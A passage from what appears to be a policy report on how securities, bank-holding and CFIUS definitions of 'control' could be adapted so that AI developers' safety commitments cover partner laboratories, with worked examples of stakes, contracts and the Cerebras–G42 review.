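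The SEC has considered using a numerical threshold to help decide who is in control. The 1969 SEC study proposed treating people as not in control if they held no more than 10% of the votes and were not directors, executives, close relatives of either or of a larger shareholder, or creditors with a veto over changes in management. The study raised concerns that people might use the rule to conceal control, and that lawyers would start to assume that everyone outside the exemption was in control, which was often untrue. Campbell thought the proposal would add little, because people with none of those connections were already at little risk of being found in control. The SEC's later *Revision of Rule 144, Rule 145 and Form 144* proposed a bright-line test for affiliates in Rule 144, which governs resales of unregistered shares. But Rule 144 still uses the same formula as Rule 405, with no percentage.

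### When does a minority stake control a company?

How much control a stake gives depends heavily on who holds the other shares. A. A. Sommer, a former SEC commissioner whom Campbell cites, observed that the more widely a company's shares are spread, the fewer a person needs for control. Cubbin and Leech (1983) quantified this in *The Effect of Shareholding Dispersion on the Degree of Control in British Companies*.

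In their model the largest shareholder has a fraction p₁ of the votes and wants a particular result. Each of the others, with fractions p₂, p₃ and so on, votes for or against that result as if by tossing a coin. Holder i therefore adds either +pᵢ or −pᵢ to the largest holder's side. These contributions average zero and have a variance of Σpᵢ², summed over everyone except the largest holder, who wins if p₁ plus the total of the contributions is above zero. With many small holders the total roughly follows a bell curve, so

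probability of winning ≈ Φ(p₁ / √Σpᵢ²)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets.

Suppose D has 20% of a laboratory and eighty other investors have 1% each. The sum of the others' squared stakes is 80 × 0.01² = 0.008, and its square root is about 0.089. Since 0.20 / 0.089 = 2.24 and Φ(2.24) is about 99%, D would get its preferred result about 99% of the time. Someone with no shares would get their preferred result half the time by luck, so 50% means no influence and 99% is close to complete control of the vote.

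If one founder has the other 80%, D wins only when the founder agrees, which is 50% of the time. The formula wrongly gives about 60%, because a bell curve is a poor approximation of a single coin toss. With only a few large holders, it is better to count the possible outcomes directly, as in the last three rows below.

| D's votes | Other shareholders | Chance that D wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Eighty with 1% each | 99% |
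| 25% | Seventy-five with 1% each | 99.8% |
| 25% | Four with 18.75% each | 69% |
| 20% | One with 80% | 50% |
| 49% | One with 51% | 50% |

A 49% stake can therefore carry less voting power than a 20% stake. Similarly, in an illustration from the 1969 study, which Campbell reprints, a family with 25% of a company does not control it because another family, whose members act as a unit, has 53%.

The model assumes that everyone votes, that a simple majority decides, and that each of the other holders decides independently and is equally likely to vote either way. Small shareholders often don't vote, which helps the largest holder. If only forty of the eighty investors voted, D's chance would rise to 99.9%. D's chance falls when investors vote together. If all eighty followed the founder's advice, they would act as a single 80% holder and D's chance would fall to 50%. Start-ups tend to have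 a few large investors who talk to each other, so the first row of the table probably overstates the chance for a developer that owns 20% of one.

The calculation also covers only shareholder votes. Sherwood couldn't get a seat on the board with his 8%, yet the model gives him about 80% if the other shares are split among holders of 1% each, which suggests considerable influence. A drafter could use the model to decide which partnerships to examine first, but would still need evidence about who runs the company.

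### Who could get the signatures?

Some courts used a narrower test, under which a person controls a company if they can get it to register its shares, whether by command or persuasion. To register them, the company must gather the required information and obtain signatures from its chief executive, its senior finance and accounting officers, and at least a majority of its directors.

Courts often treated the two tests as one, but the tests can give different answers. A hired general manager who directs the daily business arguably meets Rule 405, yet may have no way to make the owners' board sign anything. Campbell preferred the signatures test because it matched Congress's reason for regulating people in control, and because shareholders could usually work out whether they could get the signatures. He would treat a 26% shareholder who could count on help from an ally with 25% as having 51%.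 He admitted that judging persuasion would always be uncertain, because it depends on human relationships. Decades later, the court in *Platforms* relied on Rule 405's wording instead.

The idea behind the signatures test is useful for AI commitments, although the signatures themselves are irrelevant. The test is based on who can bring about the act that the law requires. The equivalent for AI would be whether the developer could get its partner to run the required safety tests and hold back a model that failed them. This is much more specific than "management and policies". But a commitment that used only this test would reward a developer for having no say over its partner's safety work, which would give it a reason not to negotiate for those powers.

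### Hard to predict, but also hard to avoid

The main complaint about Rule 405 is that people can't tell in advance whether it applies to them. The SEC's own 1969 study said the definition "provides little assistance in deciding particular cases". Campbell complained that shareholders risked liability under a test they could not apply with confidence, and paid lawyers at least $50 an hour to guess whether they met it. Control is also hard for outsiders to prove, because the important facts are in emails, board minutes and private agreements. An employee or journalist who suspects that a developer runs its partner's laboratory may have no way to show it.

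But the same vagueness makes the rule hard to avoid by restructuring ownership. It sets no ownership threshold to stay below, and Martin still fell within the definition after giving up his entire stake. A lawyer's opinion letters for the sales did not help either, because he had assumed, based on what Platforms told him, that Intermedia was not an affiliate. To get outside the definition reliably, a person has to give up the power to direct the company.

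This reply is persuasive when someone can get the evidence. The SEC had Martin's sworn testimony and documents from Intermedia's bank and brokerage accounts. A party to a private safety commitment might not get comparable evidence until it sued. The test still seems worth including in a commitment, since a single developer has few partners to examine. But the commitment also needs some way to make the developer disclose what it knows.

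Securities law places burdens on the people who have the facts in at least two ways. In *Platforms*, once the SEC had shown an unregistered sale, Martin and the company had to prove that an exemption applied, so they bore the risk of not producing the facts. Rule 410 lets a company deny that control exists if there is reasonable doubt, but the company must then state the material facts that point towards control. A safety commitment could similarly require a developer to treat each laboratory it works with closely as an affiliate or explain in writing why it isn't one.

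### Directing a project without controlling the company

Suppose D pays a laboratory, L, $30 million a year to train a model on computers that D supplies. D chooses the data, sets the schedule and owns the finished weights. L has $200 million in yearly revenue, its own board and many other customers. D decides nearly everything about the model, but it has no power over L's budget, hiring or other products. Rule 405 defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, so L is probably not D's affiliate. If D promised that its affiliates would run safety tests, the promise would not cover this model, even though D could have required those tests in the contract.

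The answer may change if L depends on D for most of its business. Securities Law Blog mentions a finding of control where one company supplied 70% of another's revenue, and Sommer thought a large customer could be in control if it could dictate the company's policies. Ordinary commercial pressure, such as a customer's threat to leave, is different because the supplier can refuse and accept the loss. Campbell took a similar view of lenders, whose usual restrictions on new debt and dividends do not let them run the borrower. No case Campbell describes fixes the point at which dependence becomes control, and a start-up that rents nearly all its computers from one developer could fall on either side.

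Whether someone has control also depends on the company's business. In another of the 1969 study's illustrations, a distinguished chemist who is vice-president for research at a chemical producer is not in control, because his role is purely scientific. The study added that the result might be different if the company mainly did research for others. Many AI laboratories are closer to that kind of research company. A developer's chief scientist who directs all the training at a small partner may be directing most of its business, unlike one who runs a single project at a large partner.

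To cover the project at the large partner, a drafter has to define control as power over how a company trains and releases the model, rather than power over its management and policies.

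## How do US bank regulators combine percentages with signs of influence?

For its first fourteen years, the US Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 defined control only by bright-line rules, such as an ownership threshold. Congress then added a test of influence. In 2020 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank and the supervisor of companies that own banks, published the shareholdings and business ties it treats as signs of that influence. Unlike the Rule 405 test, this control test is one a company can largely check before it signs a deal.

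A company that controls a bank has to submit to Federal Reserve examinations, meet capital requirements and accept limits on its other businesses. The Fed's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), which announced the current rule, traces these obligations to two aims of the Act. Companies that control banks should have the money and competence to run them safely, and companies with commercial interests should stay out of banking. To avoid these obligations, investors often want influence over a bank without legal control of it, much as an AI developer might want a partner's research without answering for the partner's safety practices.

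### Two bright lines and a third test

Under the 1956 Act, a company became a bank holding company if it held at least 25% of the voting shares of each of two or more banks, or controlled the election of a majority of their directors. *Section 7 of the Clayton Act and "Control" in Bank Holding Company* (Falco 1973) reports the Fed's estimate that the definition would cover 46 companies. Like other ownership thresholds, these tests were easy to apply, but companies could also easily avoid them by staying below the cutoff.

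The idea of a broader test already existed. An undated draft bill from the papers of Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Fed in the 1930s and 1940s, would have let the Fed decide, after a hearing, that a company had a "controlling influence" over the management or policies of banks. The draft is in the online archive FRASER.

Congress took up that approach in 1970, out of concern that an investor could stay below both bright lines and still have the power to direct a bank. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-607* (1970) added a third test, and any one of the three is now enough. A company controls another if it

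- owns, controls or has power to vote 25% or more of any class of the other's voting securities;
- controls in any manner the election of a majority of the other's directors; or
- exercises a controlling influence over the other's management or policies, as determined by the Fed after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

The 1970 law also created a presumption that a company with less than 5% of the votes is not in control. Between 5% and 25%, the Fed judged whether the company was in control.

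The Fed interpreted "controlling influence" broadly. In a 1977 decision about a company called Patagonia, it relied on an older court ruling that people can have a controlling influence without always getting their way. In 1997, a federal appeals court held that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" was enough to establish such influence. That is a lower bar than Rule 405, which requires the power to direct a company.

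The Fed's practice was also hard to predict. The Fed issued a few presumptions in 1971, revised them in 1984, and published policy statements in 1982 and 2008, but investors had to infer much of the rest from past cases. A remark quoted in National Law Review's *Will Recent Clarification of Control in Regulation Y Translate to Regulation W?* compares this to receiving the wisdom of the elders through oral tradition. Many investors gave the Fed "passivity commitments", standard promises not to try to run the company. An investor with more than 10% of the votes could often have only one or two representatives on the board, whatever the board's size.

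### The tiers

The 2020 rule keeps the three-part test and specifies when the Fed will presume a controlling influence. It took effect on September 30, 2020, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Releases Frequently Asked Questions on Final Rule for Determining "Control"* (2020). The thresholds were unchanged in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* as of February 2026.

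The table follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). The columns show the investor's share of any class of voting securities in the other company (the "target"), and each cell shows how much of a tie triggers the presumption of control. A dash means the tie triggers no presumption at that level.

| Tie to the target | Under 5% | 5% to under 10% | 10% to under 15% | 15% to under 25% | 25% or more |
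|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | Presumption of no control | Presumption of no control | No presumption either way | No presumption either way | Control |
| Investor's representatives on the board | – | 25% or more of seats | 25% or more of seats | 25% or more of seats | Control |
| Investor's representatives on a committee that can bind the target | – | – | More than 25% of seats | More than 25% of seats | Control |
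| Investor's representative as board chair | – | – | – | Yes | Control |
| Investor's employees or directors in senior management | – | The chief executive, or any two | The chief executive, or any two | Any one | Control |
| Business with the investor, as a share of the target's yearly revenues or expenses | – | 10% or more | 5% or more | 2% or more | Control |
| Business on non-market terms | – | – | Any | Any | Control |
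| Contractual limits on major decisions | – | Any | Any | Any | Control |
| Share of total equity, voting and non-voting | One third or more | One third or more | One third or more | One third or more | Control |

An investor in the last column has control under the statute itself, so it can't rebut the finding of control. The same is true of an investor that controls the election of most directors, however few shares it owns.

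Most of the rows get stricter as the shareholding rises. An investor with 6% of the votes can do business worth 9% of the target's revenue, but one with 16% has to stay below 2%. The Fed reasons that votes and commercial ties reinforce each other, so an investor with more of one is allowed less of the other. This deals with the "49% and a contract" problem that a simple threshold misses, because an investor can't use contracts to make up for the missing votes unless it drops to a lower tier.

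Two other ties trigger the presumption at any shareholding, even zero. One is a contract that lets the investor run the target or significantly influence its core decisions. The other is consolidation, where the investor includes the target in its own financial statements under US accounting rules. Those rules can require consolidation even without a majority of the votes, if the investor has a large financial exposure to the target and the power to direct the activities that matter most to its results. Mayer Brown (2020), a law firm, calls this presumption a sharp departure from the Fed's earlier approach. It would be useful in an AI commitment, because a developer's accountants already have to decide which companies to consolidate.

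The regulation also specifies how to count votes. Options and convertible securities generally count as though the investor had exercised or converted them for the maximum number of shares possible. An investor with at least 5% is also treated as controlling any shares in the target held by the investor's directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families. If a developer owns 6% of a laboratory and the developer's chief executive owns another 20%, the developer is treated as holding 26% and therefore as having control.

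There is an exception if those people hold a majority of the votes and the company itself has less than 15%. Suppose the developer's chief executive owns 60% of the laboratory. The developer then counts as holding only its own 6%, because the Fed assumes that the chief executive, not the developer, is in charge. That makes sense under the Bank Holding Company Act, which regulates companies that control banks but not individuals who do. In an AI commitment, the same exception would exclude a founder's own laboratory, one of the first places the work might go, unless another part of the definition covered it.

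The Fed also presumes that some owners keep control after selling shares. This presumption applies if an investor had at least 25% of the votes or controlled the election of most directors at any time in the past two years, and still holds at least 15%. It doesn't apply if an unrelated owner holds at least half of every voting class. So a developer that spun out a laboratory and cut its stake from 100% to 20% would still be presumed to control it for two years, even if the two companies had no contracts with each other. A new investor could buy the same 20% without triggering any presumption. In its notice, the Fed cites a 1943 court ruling that long and extensive control does not end the moment an owner sells.

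### Whose revenue counts

The first draft of the rule, published in 2019, counted a business relationship if it was large for either the investor or the target. Commenters objected that a contract gives an investor power over the target only if the target depends on that contract. The final rule therefore measures the relationship only against the target's revenues and expenses.

Suppose a small AI developer owns 10% of a large chipmaker and spends a fifth of its budget on the chipmaker's products, and those purchases provide 1% of the chipmaker's revenue. The draft rule would have presumed that the developer controlled the chipmaker. The final rule doesn't, which seems right, because the chipmaker would lose little revenue if the developer left. The chipmaker may have a lot of power over the developer, but unless it owns at least 5% of the developer's votes, their business tie doesn't trigger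 a presumption that it controls the developer.

The final rule counts the target's expenses as well as its revenues, which a legal analysis on JD Supra describes as essentially new. Commenters argued that suppliers usually have no control over their customers, except where the supplier is hard to replace. That exception is important for AI companies because computing capacity is often a start-up's largest expense and moving to another provider can be slow. A developer that held 10% of a start-up's votes and, as a supplier, accounted for 5% of its expenses would be presumed to control it.

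### What a presumption does

A presumption doesn't settle whether an investor has control. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* (2023), the Fed first issues a preliminary determination of control and states the facts behind it. It can do this whenever it concludes from the facts that an investor has the power to exercise a controlling influence.

The investor then has 30 days to respond, or longer if the Fed allows. It can submit a plan to end the control promptly, apply for approval to keep it, or contest the determination in writing, with copies of its agreements and an explanation of why it isn't in control. An investor that doesn't respond loses its right to present more information or ask for a hearing.

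If the parties dispute material facts, the Fed holds a hearing or similar proceeding, where the presumptions apply. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption normally requires the other side to produce evidence against it but does not change who has to persuade the decision-maker. The Fed then issues a final order. If it finds control, it can tell the investor to end the relationship or apply for approval.

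An investor is presumed not to have control if it holds less than 10% of every class of voting securities and has none of the ties that trigger a presumption of control. The 1970 law had protected only investors below 5%. Some commenters wanted the Fed to extend the presumption of no control to every investor that triggered no presumption of control, but the Fed refused. An investor with 20% of the votes and no other ties therefore has no presumption on either side.

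An investor that stays just below every number in the table is probably safe in practice, because the Fed wrote that it generally does not expect to find control where no presumption applies. But the investor can't be certain, because the Fed kept the power to do so, as White & Case's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Rule Updating Controlling Influence Framework* (2020) points out.

### An AI partnership under the bank rule

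The rule applies to banks and their investors, but its method can also be used for AI developers. Suppose a committed developer, D, holds 12% of the votes in a partner, P, and D's contracts supply $30 million of P's $100 million in yearly revenue. For a 12% stake, the rule presumes control when the investor's contracts supply at least 5% of the company's revenue, which is $5 million here, so D would be presumed to control P.

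D could try to rebut this by showing that P has other customers waiting for its staff and computers, or that a founder with 60% of the votes makes every decision. JD Supra's analysis suggests that facts the presumptions ignore, such as the presence of a larger shareholder, may still help an investor rebut them.

If D held 4.9% of the votes instead of 12% and nothing else changed, D would go from a presumption of control to a presumption of no control. D would have the same commercial power over P, which would still lose 30% of its revenue if D ended the contracts. Keeping the 12% stake and cutting the contracts to 4% of P's revenue would help D less. It would remove the presumption of control, but D would still have too many votes for the presumption of no control.

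The Fed required some shares because ordinary lenders and large customers also have power over the companies they deal with, and it did not want to treat them all as controlling owners. But this requirement leaves a gap that an AI company could use. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on Control* (2020) observes that investors who stay below 5% of the votes can keep consent rights, which let them block decisions. Such an investor could also supply all of the target's computers and hold non-voting shares, as long as its total equity stayed under a third. It would trigger no presumption of control unless it also managed or consolidated the target.

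The Fed's reserved power might still reach that investor. In a footnote to its notice, the Fed says that business relationships that are difficult to replace and necessary for core functions could create controlling influence, even where the numbers do not raise a presumption. A long-term supply of computers to an AI laboratory would often fit that description. A commitment that copied the table without the reserved power would not cover such a relationship.

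Copying the row on contractual limits would cause a different problem. The regulation's examples include rights to restrict the target's activities. Under the notice, a restriction on materially changing the target's policies or procedures would generally count too. If D owned 5% of a laboratory and negotiated a right to stop it from releasing models that failed a safety test, D would probably be presumed to control the laboratory. As with the narrower test modelled on the SEC signatures, a developer could avoid that result by not asking for the right.

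Bank holding companies raised a similar complaint, because they use contracts to keep the companies they invest in within the activities that the Act allows. The Fed made only a small concession. A contract term that gives the investor a reasonable way to reduce its stake if the company goes beyond those activities generally doesn't count as a limit, but a term that bans the company from doing so does. A safety commitment could go further by not counting safety conditions as limits.

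### Objections in the rulemaking

Many commenters thought the thresholds were too low. Some argued that Congress had meant "actual control", which requires much more influence than the Fed has traditionally looked for, and that the rule would discourage banks from investing in technology start-ups. At least one proposed that the business presumption begin at 50% of revenues or expenses for an investor with 5% to 10% of the votes, 33% for one with 10% to 15%, and 25% for one with more. The Fed kept its thresholds, replying that they were reasonable and consistent with its past practice, the statute and the case law.

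The commenters' figures would have allowed D's 30%, because their limit at 12% of the votes is 33%. They would also have let a developer with 6% of the votes provide almost half of a partner's revenue. That may be tolerable in banking, where the Fed has other powers over an unsafe relationship, but an AI commitment has no such powers behind it.

Another objection was that the business presumptions treat influence over a contract as influence over a company. The same distinction probably keeps a single training project outside Rule 405. Some commenters suggested that the Fed drop the percentages and presume control only when an investor threatens to end the business relationship to get its way. The Fed answered that it has long regarded business relationships as a means of control. It thought a presumption based on threats would complicate the rule, but accepted that threats could be relevant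 evidence.

The commenters had the better argument on the lowest figures, because it is hard to see how 2% of a company's expenses gives an investor leverage over it, even with 15% of the votes. But their alternative can miss real influence, because a company that depends on an investor will often comply before anyone makes a threat, and a threat made in a private call leaves little evidence. The distinction also matters less for a safety commitment, because the commitment may need to cover a single training contract.

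The Fed also agreed that an investor's influence depends on who owns the rest of the target, as in the voting calculation for Rule 405. It left this factor out because it would complicate the rule, and because an investor could then trigger a presumption of control just because other shareholders sold their shares. It added that under the statute several companies can control the same target at once.

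Other commenters thought the rule too permissive. They said the old system worked well, and that fixed presumptions would let companies gain more influence over banks without becoming subject to bank regulation. At least one wanted the Fed to keep its discretion to review each case on its facts. The Fed replied that it could still do so, and that it did not expect outcomes to change much because the rule mostly wrote down its existing practice. Cleary Gottlieb criticised the Fed for dismissing objections with little reasoning, and the notice does often rely on past practice without justifying it. The thresholds reflect the regulator's accumulated judgment, and the notice includes no study showing that influence changes at 5%, 10% or 15%.

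### Does this work without a regulator?

The table relies on the Fed to keep explaining and correcting it, so a contract that copied the table would lack that support. The Fed's notice repeatedly tells companies to contact the Fed or its staff about whether a particular director represents an investor or whether a particular veto is a limiting right. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions about Regulation Y* gives staff interpretations that the staff can revise as new questions come up.

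The total equity test multiplies the investor's share of each class of stock by the value of that class in the target's accounts, adds the results, and divides by the target's total equity. Losses reduce the value of the common stock but not the preferred stock, which is paid out first. Suppose a start-up has raised $100 million by selling preferred stock and has lost $60 million, leaving $40 million of equity. An investor with 20% of the preferred stock holds $20 million of it, which is 50% of total equity and well over the one-third threshold.

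Commenters pointed this out before the Fed finished the rule, but the Fed kept the basic formula. On the day the rule took effect, the Fed clarified that an investor with less than a third of every class counts as having less than a third of the total (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Issues FAQs on Newly Effective Bank Control Framework Amendments*, 2020). AI start-ups often raise large sums through preferred stock and spend them before they earn much, so a private commitment that copied the formula without the clarification would turn many small investments into affiliates.

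A contract could include much of the rest. The developer could give an independent auditor a yearly list of its shareholdings, board seats and contracts with other AI companies. The auditor would apply the table and issue a preliminary finding wherever a presumption was met. The developer would then have 30 days to bring the partner under the commitment, end the relationship or contest the finding before an arbitrator. The contract could go further than the Fed by making the developer prove that it isn't in control.

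The auditor would also need the partner's total revenues and expenses. The developer may not have these figures, but it can ask for them when it invests. The Fed says that an investor's right to the information it needs to apply the presumptions generally does not count as a contractual limit on the target, and a private version of the test could include the same rule. If the developer failed to get the figures, the contract could treat the threshold as met.

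An arbitrator could not give orders to a partner that never signed, but it could still order the developer to stop supplying computers or to use whatever contract rights it has. The Fed's final order is similarly directed at the investor, which has to end the relationship or seek approval for it.

A body that acts on its own initiative is harder to replace. The Fed can open a case whenever it sees signs of control, and it examines the bank holding companies it supervises and collects regular reports from them. An arbitrator waits for someone to bring a claim. If only the developer's customers or investors can bring one, they may not want to, so the contract would have to let the auditor start a case without their permission and guarantee the auditor's fees. A private arbitrator with the reserved power to find control "on other facts and circumstances" would also lack the Fed's fifty years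 of decisions to draw on, and a developer might reasonably refuse to sign unless the contract listed the kinds of facts that count.

The work of designing a test is a smaller obstacle, because the Fed has already done most of it. Negotiators would mainly have to argue about which numbers to change.

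## When does CFIUS find that a small investor has control?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of US government departments, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, that reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. It judges whether a small investor has control by looking at what the investor could decide or block, and has no table of shareholdings like the Fed's. Under its rules, an investor with 7% of the votes can have control even when another with 20% does not.

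CFIUS has authority to review a deal if it finds that the deal could result in foreign control, but that finding doesn't mean the investment is unlawful or risky. Under the U.S. Code (2018), a review can last 45 days, and an investigation can add 45 more or, in extraordinary circumstances, 60. CFIUS can clear the deal or attach conditions to it. If the deal still threatens national security, the President can prohibit it and have the Attorney General ask a court to make the investor sell. Courts cannot review the President's decision.

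Investors file most notices voluntarily, but CFIUS can also open a review itself. The law firm Pillsbury warned clients in 2018 that CFIUS can do this at any time if a deal was not reported.

### Ten decisions instead of a percentage

The Treasury regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (31 CFR 800.208, current eCFR text) defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity". This power can come from a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes, or from board seats, proxies, a special share, contracts, formal or informal arrangements to act together, or other means.

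Rule 405 refers to "management and policies" and leaves readers to work out which decisions matter. The CFIUS definition lists them:

1. selling, leasing, pledging or otherwise transferring any of the company's principal assets, including intangible ones;
2. reorganising, merging or dissolving the company;
3. closing, moving or substantially altering its production, operating, or research and development facilities;
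4. major spending, issues of shares or debt, dividends and the operating budget;
5. choosing new business lines or ventures;
6. entering, ending or not fulfilling significant contracts;
7. policies on the treatment of non-public technical, financial or other proprietary information;
8. appointing or dismissing officers and senior managers;
9. appointing or dismissing employees with access to critical or other sensitive technology, or to classified government information;
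10. changing the company's founding documents on any of these matters.

Much of this list could apply to running an AI laboratory. A developer would have power over listed matters if it could close a partner's research site, choose the partner's next product, decide who sees the partner's training methods, or dismiss the engineers who handle the partner's model weights. The weights may also be a principal intangible asset. Safety testing and model release are not on the list, but it also covers "similarly important matters", and few decisions are more important to a company whose main product is a model. Someone drafting a safety commitment could add both to the list.

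As under Rule 405, an investor can have control even if it never uses its power. CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301* reproduces an example from a related regulation in which a foreign company buys half the shares of a business whose important decisions need more than half the votes, and promises not to use its rights for ten years. CFIUS can still review the purchase. The ten-year promise only postpones control, whereas the 20% investor without control has signed an irrevocable agreement that completely rules it out.

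"Dominant minority" has no numerical threshold. The Treasury Department's *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2008) explains that the definition "eschews bright lines" and that neither shares nor board seats necessarily decide the matter. Whether a minority is dominant presumably depends on who holds the rest of the shares, as in the voting calculation for Rule 405.

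Investors who act together can have control that none of them has alone. Suppose an American owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors own 10% each. The five control the company only if they have an informal arrangement to vote as a block, even though their combined votes can only tie with the American's. OFAC would add up the five stakes either way. The CFIUS approach is fairer to strangers who happen to own shares in the same company, but someone has to find evidence of an arrangement that the investors may never have written down.

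### Where the examples put the line

The regulation's examples, summarised below, assume that no other facts are relevant.

| Investor's stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
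| 20% | Irrevocable passivity agreement and two standard minority protections | No |
| 49% of a partnership | None | No |
| 49% of a partnership | Can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards | Yes |
| 2% of a partnership | Runs it as general partner | Yes |

The size of a stake is almost no guide to whether CFIUS will find control. At an AI start-up, an investor with 7% could end the contract that supplies the company's computers. An investor with 9% can't appoint or dismiss anyone, but the board needs its consent to fire senior executives, so those executives have a good reason to listen to it. The Fed's rule also treats many vetoes as signs of control, but only if the investor has at least 5% of the votes, while CFIUS has no such minimum.

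When the Treasury revised the rules after a 2018 statute, commenters complained that the threshold for control was too low and discouraged foreign investment. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) kept the definition, on the grounds that Congress had not asked for a narrower one and that changing a well-established standard would not make deals more predictable. These are reasons to keep an existing standard, but they don't explain why a 7% investor with one contractual right should count as controlling the whole company.

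The low threshold is easier to defend when a finding of control leads only to a review. Pillsbury estimated in 2018 that CFIUS cleared perhaps 90% or more of the deals submitted to it, although a smaller share of the Chinese ones. In a safety commitment, by contrast, a finding of control could make the developer liable for everything its partner does.

### Vetoes that only protect an investment

A minority investor needs some protection against a majority that might strip the company of its value. The regulation therefore lists rights that do not "in themselves" give control:

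- blocking a sale or pledge of all or substantially all the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy or liquidation;
- blocking contracts between the company and its majority investors or their affiliates;
- blocking company guarantees of those investors' debts;
- buying enough new shares to keep the same percentage when the company issues more;
- blocking changes to the existing rights of the investor's class of shares;
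- blocking changes to the founding documents on any of these points.

These rights keep the majority from taking the investor's money, but they don't let the investor run the business. The difference between such a right and control can be small. If D owns 13% of a laboratory, a right to stop the laboratory from selling its whole business to a rival is a standard protection, but a right to stop it from licensing its best model to the same rival could be control, because that model may be one of its principal assets.

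CFIUS considers protections outside the list case by case. A right to block the release of a model that fails a safety test would be one of these. It resembles a minority protection because it only prevents harm, but it also gives the investor a say over the laboratory's main product. A private commitment should state whether such a right counts as control, since the parties would have no agency to ask.

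### Why 10% is not a safe harbour

CFIUS does not treat a purchase as a control transaction if it leaves the foreign investor with 10% or less of the votes and is "solely for the purpose of passive investment". Under the second condition, according to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.243 Solely for the purpose of passive investment*, the investor must not plan or intend to exercise control. It must also have no rights that would amount to control, gain no special access to technology or decisions, have no purpose other than passive investment, and do nothing inconsistent with that purpose.

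An investor that buys 7% on the open market and does nothing more meets this test. One that buys 9% and negotiates power over important matters fails it and has control. One that buys 5% with the right to fill one of eleven board seats is not passive either, but CFIUS would have to decide whether the investor has control. The Treasury wrote in 2008 that its rules "do not provide, and never have provided" an exemption based on the 10% figure alone.

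An investor can own more than 10% without having control, as the 13% example shows. But an investor that stays below 10% can lose its protection if its behaviour changes. If a developer bought 8% of a start-up as a passive investment and later began choosing which researchers the start-up hired, the developer would no longer meet the conditions, even if its stake stayed at 8%.

### Covered investments, the category below control

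An investor can learn a company's technical secrets without controlling it. In 2018 Congress therefore let CFIUS review some investments that fall short of control. These "covered investments" are in US businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* sets out three rights, any one of which is enough:

- access to material non-public technical information;
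- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate a director;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or personal data.

No minimum stake applies. In one example, a foreign investor with no earlier stake makes a covered investment by buying 4% of a company that makes a critical technology, along with the right to send someone to watch board meetings. The same 4% is also a covered investment if it comes instead with a right to be consulted about licensing the technology, even though the company could ignore the advice.

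Technical information counts if it is not public and is necessary to design, develop, test or produce a critical technology. Financial results don't count. According to an example in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information*, a bare notice that the company has finished a prototype doesn't count either. A comparable rule for an AI laboratory would cover the methods and data behind a model but not the news that training had finished.

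When an investor already cleared by CFIUS increases its stake, new rights matter more than the additional shares. An investor cleared with 4% and an observer's seat can go up to 9% without making another covered investment, provided it gains no further access or rights. If the extra 5% comes with a right to appoint a director, CFIUS can review the deal again. An AI commitment could likewise require a developer to reassess a partner whenever the developer gains a new right in that partner, whether or not it buys shares.

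The statute defines critical technologies mainly through lists of weapons, nuclear items, dangerous pathogens and export-controlled goods. These lists don't name AI research, although CFIUS encourages companies to mention it in their filings even when it is a sideline. A safety commitment would therefore need its own list of assets, such as model weights and training code.

The CFIUS rules do use a percentage to help determine which deals require a filing. Those deals include certain ones in which a foreign government acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business. The eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets that interest at 25% or more of the votes in the US business. A commitment could similarly use a percentage to determine when a developer must report a partnership, and a test of rights to determine whether the partner is an affiliate.

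### Non-voting shares in an AI chipmaker

Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips, was a borderline case under these rules in 2024. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares, for a stake of more than 5% (Edwards, *Report Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*, 2024). G42 also provided more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue (Bloomberg Law, *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO*, 2025).

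The companies first notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reports that they then changed the deal to non-voting shares, argued that CFIUS had no reason to review it, and asked to withdraw their notice. Withdrawal requires the committee's approval. The review delayed Cerebras's plan to sell shares to the public, and the company did not announce until March 31, 2025 that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS.

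Under the Fed's tiers, a switch to non-voting shares can make a large difference, because business ties count only when the investor has at least 5% of the votes. The switch should matter less to CFIUS, whose definition of control includes contracts and whose covered investments don't depend on votes. The strength of the argument therefore depended on the rest of the agreement between the two companies. Outsiders can't tell whether CFIUS accepted the argument, because the law keeps filings confidential. Investors also have few published decisions to learn from as a result, so they rely heavily on the regulation's invented examples.

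### Borrowing the test for a safety commitment

Of the US tests so far, this one comes closest to covering the decisions that a safety commitment is about. It covers technical information, research facilities and key staff, and a developer can't avoid it by keeping its stake small. But a veto gives a developer less power than the word "control" suggests. The 9% investor can stop the company from firing an executive but can't make it run a safety test. If D promised that every company it "controls" in this sense would run such tests, it would be making a promise it often couldn't keep, as Ipreo did in *Symbiont*. A better clause would require D to use whatever rights it has, such as by refusing consent to a release until the partner has done the tests.

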